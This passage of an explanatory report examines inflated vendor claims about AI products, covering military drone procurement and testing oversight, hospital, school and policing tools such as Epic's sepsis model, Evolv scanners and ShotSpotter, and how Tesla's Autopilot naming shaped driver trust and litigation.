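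The contract also determines who controls the data. If the drone misses vehicles parked under trees, the flight recordings would show how often. But if the vendor owns them, the army may be unable to give them to an independent tester or a competing company. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble securing rights to data and intellectual property. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers and contract specialists, and still wanted more training.

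GAO also found that the Pentagon did not require officials to record what they learned from AI purchases. A second unit could therefore buy the same drone, relying on the same vendor claims, without knowing what the first unit had learned. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' tests of new weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints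 new leader* (2025) reports that the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

Accounts differ on how many civilian jobs the office had before the cut. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised positions, which would make the cut 76%. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. By GAO's figures, the office lost two-thirds of its civilian positions and later regained about a quarter of them.

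The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that often defeats drones.

Oversight is thinnest for a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which aims to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. In February 2026 the office was watching 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests. GAO identified a risk, and nobody has confirmed that a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts, but a smaller office is also less likely to find such a case.

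By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A Pentagon official said this was because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since AI can quickly combine details scattered across many documents. But some of the reports had been public for years, so an adversary could already have copies. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site on August 17, though no longer linked, and republished them.

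Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports. They noted in their letter that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Without public reports, outside experts have less information to check a manufacturer's claims against.

### Anduril's drones and boats

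Anduril, an American company, develops autonomous weapons before offering them to the government, whereas most defence contractors are paid in advance. It has described its Altius drone as battle-ready. In November 2025 one Altius dived 8,000 feet into the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and another spiralled to earth in a separate test, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

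Two crashes do not disprove the claim. Anduril called them isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. It did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed. A buyer would need to know how often flights fail in conditions like those of the war it expects to fight. "Battle-ready" is also close to puffery because it doesn't specify a battle or a failure rate.

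Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". This is checkable in principle, but Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the company's equipment, citing state secrecy laws. Britain's Defence Ministry, which had announced a £30 million contract to supply Altius drones to Ukraine, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. That is evidence in Anduril's favour, though the ministry has an interest in defending its purchase.

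The evidence against an earlier drone, the Ghost, is stronger. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and one said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. It redesigned the drone and delivered the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. The first Ghost was not ready for that battlefield, but Reuters cites no earlier promise that it would withstand jamming.

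Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, quotes the company as saying "we do fail … a lot", which it attributes to running thousands of tests a year. Anduril also said that in an exercise, an American brigade with Ghost X "performed 300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without it. An army cannot use that figure without knowing how the company measured effectiveness and how else the units differed.

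The most serious allegation concerns Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut down automatically during a Navy exercise in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. Crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. Four sailors then wrote a report complaining of safety violations and "contracting performer misguidances", and warned that somebody could die if the company did not correct the software. The Wall Street Journal obtained the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's article. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

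The word "misguidances" suggests the sailors believed the company had told them something untrue. If so, this was an overclaim as well as a failed test. But the passage doesn't include what Anduril's staff had said, so readers can't compare their claims with the boats' performance.

Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the bad publicity on established contractors who "fight dirty". Albergotti (2025) comments in *Anduril CEO* that the company is doing very well if failed tests are the worst its critics can find. This is a good defence of a prototype but a weaker one of Altius, which Anduril had already sent to Ukraine and Taiwan when the two drones crashed in Florida.

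### Helsing's drones in Ukraine

European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports that the German company Helsing had announced plans to build 6,000 "AI-guided" HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. Germany's armed forces pay for them.

In January 2026 Bloomberg described an internal German military presentation about trials of Helsing's HX-2 drone. Some of the drones had failed to take off. Others lacked components for AI guidance in the final approach, mid-flight navigation and visual target recognition, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Germany would not order more until Ukraine showed interest.

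Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many drones failed at take-off. It said Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use and that the company was delivering several hundred a month. It also said the drone had achieved hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya (Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*).

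Results from Ukraine were much worse. The HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%, according to figures from a Ukrainian document that the German newspaper WELT obtained and Militarnyi summarised. Most of the misses had technical causes, including unstable video and difficulty finding targets, and had little to do with Russian air defences.

Fourteen flights are too few to measure a hit rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out a rate near 100% in those conditions. If each flight had the same chance of success, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 65%. A drone that hit its target 95% of the time would have about a three-in-a-billion chance of doing this badly in 14 flights.

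Helsing's test results may still be accurate, because hitting targets is easier on a test range than on a battlefield. The company told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to allow a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to conditions there. The small number of flights is a fair reason not to condemn the drone, but it also left buyers with little basis for expecting the near-perfect hit rate in combat. When DW asked in April about the current hit rate, Helsing did not answer.

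The missing components are a more direct problem. If the German presentation was right, the drones without them were not AI-guided, which contradicts a specific claim about those units. How serious this is depends on how many drones lacked the parts and whether the buyers knew.

Ukrainian soldiers told DW about several shortcomings that they did not want to make public. They have good reason, since Russia could exploit the information. As a result, people who see the failures often have to keep quiet about them, while manufacturers can still advertise their successes.

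### The case for buying fast

Slow purchases also depend on untested claims, and for longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the expected time for a major American programme to deliver its first usable capability at more than 12 years. Programmes pass their early reviews on "paperwork and promises rather than actual product performance", and soldiers use older equipment while they wait. The US Army has spent eight years and three attempts on an augmented-reality headset for close combat. It produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. If the Army had tested a few dozen with soldiers first, it might have built far fewer.

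In a war, a mediocre weapon may also be much better than none. Anduril says that jamming in Ukraine at one stage left many drones with effective hit rates of 10% to 15%, so a rate of 36% might be respectable. In defending its methods, Anduril cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

Still, armies need to know a drone's hit rate. A commander who believed a drone almost never missed would send one against a tank. At a hit rate of 36%, the commander would have to send seven for a 95% chance of at least one hit, assuming the flights were independent. The drone could be worth buying at either rate, but at the lower one the army would need to order many more and plan its attacks differently.

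Anduril's Ghost drone supports the case for buying quickly, because front-line use soon exposed its weakness and Anduril responded with a new version. Advocates of fast buying should also want Germany to wait for Ukraine's assessment of the HX-2, as it has reportedly decided to do, because this ties the next order to users' experience. Taiwan received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, but it is not at war, so it will learn little from early delivery unless its army tests the drones hard.

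In November 2025, Hegseth described his approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if failures happen early and cheaply, and if somebody notices them. Cutting the number of independent testers makes failures harder to notice. A fast track also doesn't guarantee speed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes had started with immature technology, and that some were ending with nothing that troops could use.

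Testing does not have to slow a purchase down much. GAO found that successful companies involve testers early and test repeatedly as they develop a product, and that the Pentagon's policies for its main purchasing routes largely omit these practices. Maven eventually adopted a similar approach. Its staff gave fairly small contracts to several vendors, tried their products before making larger commitments, and began adding performance requirements to later contracts.

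### A vendor that set limits

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to restrict how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused the day before. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

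A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by 2–1 on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

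The Pentagon has an understandable reason to object to such terms, because a military does not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it may carry out. It could have met that concern by buying from another supplier, but the designation also kept Claude out of contractors' work on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

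The dispute is limited evidence that vendors lose business by admitting doubts about their products, because Anthropic lost the business for refusing a contract term, not for reporting poor results. The two prohibitions restrict how the Pentagon may use Claude and don't specify how often it makes mistakes. Other vendors might still conclude that they should accept every use and keep their doubts to themselves, which would make overclaiming worse. But a vendor could accept "any lawful use" and also disclose that its model misidentifies one target in ten. The Pentagon would need that figure because, under such a contract, it alone decides whether the model is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

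## What happens when hospitals, schools and cities buy on a vendor's word?

Few hospitals, schools or police departments have anything like an army's test range. They often start from a figure that the vendor supplies and learn how the product performs after they have signed. Four American products show what can follow:

| Product | What the vendor advertised | What buyers had to go on | What outsiders found | What followed |
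|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (summaries of patient records) | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | The company's own error measure | Texas alleged that the figure was probably wrong | A 2024 settlement with no fine |
| Epic (sepsis warnings) | A score of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients by risk | Epic's own validation | 0.63 in a test at the University of Michigan | A revised model in 2022 |
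| Evolv (weapon scanners) | Detection of all weapons without stopping for harmless items | Marketing and, at some schools, a pilot | A missed knife and many false alarms | A 2024 FTC order that let some schools cancel |
| ShotSpotter (gunshot detection) | 97% accuracy | A contract formula that ignored false alarms | New York police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts | New York renewed the contract in 2025 |

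### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company said the software wrote notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". On its website, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate", both below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false model output that is worded confidently. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

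An error rate like this is the number of severe errors found, divided by the amount of text checked. Its meaning depends on choices that the percentage doesn't reveal. Someone has to decide which errors are severe, and whether leaving out an allergy counts as a hallucination. If each summary has 20 sentences, a company that counts errors per sentence can report a rate up to 20 times lower than one that counts faulty summaries. Errors that reviewers miss also make the reported rate too low.

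A rate this low is also very hard to prove. If the unit is a summary, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The company could have used software to check them, but then the result would depend on what the software missed. The true rate matters to patients because 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors at the advertised rate, but 5,400 at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

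The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate", which is a weaker claim than a measurement showing that the true rate was higher. Pieces settled in September 2024. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed none. Pieces must explain in its advertising what its error measures mean, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

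Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not decide whether it had. The settlement should help future hospital buyers understand an advertised rate, but it did not provide an independent test for hospitals already using the software.

### A sepsis model outside its maker's data

Epic Systems makes patient-record software that many American hospitals use. The software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

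Epic reported an AUC, or "area under the curve", of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test by people other than the maker on data the maker did not choose. They used the records of adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its alarms were correct.

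The two AUCs differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called its definition, based on billing codes alone, "imprecise". A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis but not the hour at which the patient fell ill, and a warning is useful only if it comes before the staff know. Epic's large sample could not fix this, because adding records doesn't change what the definition measures.

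Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, according to the health news site STAT. That advice is consistent with a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. So it could have done worse than a cancer centre expected even if the centre had relied on Michigan's figure instead of Epic's. Both studies used data from before the revision, so neither shows how well the revised model works.

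### Scanners at the school door

Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects carried by people walking through it. The company said the scanner used AI to tell weapons from harmless items. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely promised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore personal items such as laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In its complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metallic objects.

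In October 2022 an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all unarmed students set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning. Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but it told schools that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts for items likely to cause false alarms. Following this advice would make the system much more like the metal detectors that schools had paid extra to avoid.

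Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the order in December 2024. The order requires Evolv to have reliable evidence for claims about its scanners' performance. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but without a refund for the time they had already used the scanners. FTC Commissioner Holyoak (2024) backed the complaint but opposed the right to cancel.

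According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the order did not let schools cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought and deployed more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The order probably excluded these schools because they had seen the scanners for themselves or had enough at stake to investigate. But a pilot, like everyday use, reveals false alarms much better than missed weapons. To measure misses, somebody has to carry test weapons through the scanner repeatedly.

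New York City's 2024 subway pilot had the same limitation. In 2,749 scans over 30 days, police counted 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was about 4%, far below the 50% at the school, but only about 9% of the alarms were correct even if every knife counts as a weapon. The figures do not include any weapons that the scanners missed. Evolv was more cautious than the city in this case, since its chief executive had already said that subways were a poor place to use the scanners, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*.

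### Counting gunshots

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses acoustic sensors to pick up bangs that might be gunfire. Software filters the sounds, then company staff listen to the recording and decide, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which calculated 97.63% accuracy for 2022, when ShotSpotter sent out about 270,000 alerts. The audit used the company's own records of alerts and of errors reported by police departments. It counted an alert as correct unless a department reported a problem and SoundThinking agreed that it had made a mistake.

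Edgeworth saw that customers who rarely report errors could inflate the result, so it removed them and recalculated. Accuracy fell by less than 1%. This small drop is reassuring only if the remaining customers report most of their false alarms. An officer who arrives at an empty street often can't tell whether the alert was false, so has little to report.

New York's contract measured something different again. Since 2022 it has required ShotSpotter to reach 90% on this formula:

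performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula doesn't subtract false alarms, and sending more of them raises the score. If an area has 100 outdoor shootings and the system catches 50, its score is 50%. If it also sends 400 alerts about fireworks, its score rises to 90%, because the formula divides its 450 alerts by 500, the sum of those alerts and the 50 missed shootings. SoundThinking calls it "absolutely false" that it has no liability for false alerts, but a customer could not use this measure to hold it to account for them.

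The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024) instead measured how often officers responding to an alert confirmed a shooting. In the months it sampled, they did so for 8% to 20% of alerts. In June 2023, officers confirmed shootings for 122 of 940 alerts (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could neither confirm nor rule out a shooting for the other 771 (82%). They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs.

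SoundThinking (2024) replied that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn’t evidence of absence". Revolvers do not eject shell casings, shooters may pick casings up, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in the city goes unreported to 911.

The company is right that 13% is not the share of alerts that were correct. On the audit's counts, that share could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 unresolved alerts was gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were. But the advertised 97% has the same problem, because it counts unresolved alerts as correct unless a customer complains. Each side's figure depends on classifying most of the alerts in its favor.

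Other evidence suggests that false alarms are more common than SoundThinking says. The 5% that officers judged unfounded is more than ten times the 0.36% that Edgeworth found across all customers in 2022. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents criminal defendants and opposes the technology, obtained police records of 75,266 alerts from 2015 to 2024, of which officers had confirmed 16.57%. Around July 4 and New Year's Eve, alerts rose sharply and the share confirmed fell, which would happen if the system mistook fireworks for guns. This isn't proof, because some people do fire guns on those nights. SoundThinking answered the audit with recordings of what it says are obvious gunshots that police never confirmed, but it chose the recordings itself, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample would be.

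ShotSpotter can be useful even if many of its alerts are false. In June 2023, nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Police also reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor shots, though publicly available data had suggested a 5-minute difference. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* reports that researchers found quicker detection and response in Kansas City and Chicago but no gain in public safety.

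The audit advised the police not to renew without a fuller evaluation. The police disagreed, saying that losing the system might endanger the public. In February 2025 the comptroller sent the renewal back over procedural flaws, and less than two weeks later SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million.

Other cities are still divided. Detroit's council renewed its contract by five votes to four in June 2026. In November, Chicago's council gave officials 30 days to award a contract for a ShotSpotter replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). In December, Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system, FireFLY. Most research on gunshot detection technology concerns ShotSpotter (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).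 Phoenix had its own evaluation, in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12, but the police had not yet given Axios their recent evaluations.

### What buyers knew and who bore the cost

New York's police did test ShotSpotter first, in a pilot that began in 2015, and they tracked confirmed alerts from the start. But they published no results for nine years, while expanding the system. A trial protects the public only if the buyer counts the errors that matter and makes the contract depend on them. Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, wanted a clause that would cut ShotSpotter's fee if it produced too many false positives, according to Smart Cities Dive.

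Secrecy also made the products harder to check. Epic's model was proprietary, which the Michigan researchers criticised. SoundThinking did not tell New York's police exactly where its sensors were, so the auditors struggled to verify that they were in the right places. A privacy review by New York University's Policing Project had recommended that the company agree not to share sensor locations. Evolv's contracts with schools, meanwhile, generally ran for several years, so a school that discovered the problems in its first term could not easily leave.

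The people who signed these contracts bore few of the consequences. A patient is harmed if a summary invents a diagnosis or a sepsis alarm fails to sound, and students wait in line for bag searches or sit in class with someone whose knife the scanner missed. With ShotSpotter, the burden depends on where people live. Brooklyn Defender Services calculates that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the city average, while white and Asian residents live in precincts with 50% fewer. Officers respond to each alert expecting gunfire. The auditors found that the sensors were generally in areas with many shootings, so those residents would also gain the most from a system that works.

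### Power, water and other control systems

An error in a power station or water plant could affect many more people. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance advises operators to consider whether they need AI, find out from vendors how their products use it, and test it before it can affect live equipment. It also calls for human oversight and a way to keep operating safely if the AI fails, and it advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

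None of the enforcement cases and lawsuits described so far concerns a control system, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of a vendor overstating what its AI could do in such a system. This is only weak evidence that vendors in this market are more careful, because utilities have security reasons to keep failures private, and a plant's older safety equipment may block a bad decision before it has effects that outsiders would notice.

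## Do inflated claims change how people judge and take risks?

Most people judge an AI product by its name, its advertising or the news and act on that judgement, whereas hospitals and armies can ask the vendor for evidence. Inflated claims could lead people to overtrust a system, meaning they rely on it more than its performance warrants. Exaggerated warnings about AI could alarm people into directing money and attention to the wrong danger. People who have heard many false claims could also become cynical and ignore a true one. Researchers know most about overtrust, mainly from studies of drivers.

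### What a name suggests to drivers

Many new cars can stay in a lane and keep a set distance from the car in front. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, where a Level 5 car could do all the driving, anywhere. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American car insurers fund, tested whether the name of a Level 2 system affects what drivers think is safe. Its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes the survey, which covered five names: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Each participant answered questions about two randomly chosen names. The researchers did not tell participants who made the systems or what the systems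 did.

Of the people asked about the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. More people also thought they could safely text or read a book with Autopilot, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

Sumagaysay (2019), in *Study*, reports a sample of 2,005 drivers, so about 800 people must have answered questions about each name. With groups that large, chance is very unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. Random assignment also means the people asked about Autopilot were probably no more trusting than the others. The survey is good evidence that the name made a difference, but it doesn't show why. Many participants had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and their answers may reflect years of news stories as well as the word itself. IIHS could have separated the effect of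 the word from that of the news coverage by including an invented name with a similar meaning.

Names can also make people too cautious. Cadillac designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods if they watch the road, but at most a third of participants thought doing so was safe.

### What owners do

IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, about 200 per system. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. None of the three systems could safely replace a driver. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

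IIHS suggests that marketing contributed to the differences. Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, while the word "Assist" in the name of Nissan's system implies that the driver is still in charge. But the owners had chosen their cars, and the groups differed in other ways. Both were mostly men, but most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The systems also behaved differently, and a driver who spends an hour on the highway without touching the wheel learns about the car from that experience, regardless of its advertising.

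The two surveys also rank the systems differently. Autopilot had the most misleading name in 2019, but Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving in 2022. If the name were the main influence on regular users, Autopilot should have come first both times. With groups of 200, chance could account for much of the gap between Super Cruise's 53% and Autopilot's 42%, but ProPILOT's 12% is clearly lower.

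Drivers can misunderstand a system even without advertising. In another IIHS study from 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz with lane centering and adaptive cruise control. Most did not understand what was happening when the car failed to detect a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. A short briefing on the dashboard symbols did not solve this, though it helped people notice when lane centering had switched off. More accurate advertising would therefore remove only some of the overtrust.

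### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Since May 2021, Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this when Tesla published the claim, and the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that they still could not in December 2025.

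Tesla's wording could be read as either a forecast or a claim about the present. A company can design a system "to be able to" drive alone without having succeeded yet, but a buyer could easily take the phrase to mean that the car already does. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026).

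The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it went further than the DMV required and discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, as Carscoops (2026) and Electrek report. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that the company would keep its licences. The case changed what Tesla tells buyers, but the change came more than four years after the DMV says the advertising began, and Tesla never had to stop selling cars.

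Tesla had sued the DMV four days before that announcement. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company wants a court to overturn the finding. According to EVMagz, Tesla argues the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could drive without human supervision.

The 2019 survey gives Tesla some support. Only 6% of participants thought they could nap with Autopilot on, so few people seem to have taken the name to mean that the car needed no driver. But drivers can still be in danger if they trust the car to cope for the few seconds it takes to pick something up.

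### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit for that road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

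McGee's evidence shows in unusual detail what a driver believed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records his testimony that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for staying in control. He also believed that if a parked car was in the way, "it would stop and not hit it". His general picture of the system was fairly accurate, but he was wrong about its ability to stop for a parked car, which was the capability that mattered that night.

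It is much harder to say where he got that belief. Tesla had aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it, or that he had heard or read what Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said about the car. McGee said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He had not read the warnings in the owner's manual never to depend on the system to avoid a collision.

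His own experience may have influenced him more than any video. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Each time nothing went wrong, he had a little more reason to trust the car to keep him safe. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers turn on Autopilot on two-lane country roads, although the manual said the steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads.

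Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, blamed the crash on McGee's complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. She conceded she had no study or data showing that the name confused users. IIHS had published its survey about names six years earlier, though a survey of other drivers could not show what McGee was thinking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, had also concluded that the name was misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control".

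In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

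The verdict does not establish that Tesla's advertising caused the crash. Jurors could consider how Tesla had promoted Autopilot, but they did not have to decide how much the promotion had influenced McGee. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. Claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings went ahead. Bloom also allowed the families to seek punitive damages, writing that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, according to Fortune (2025).

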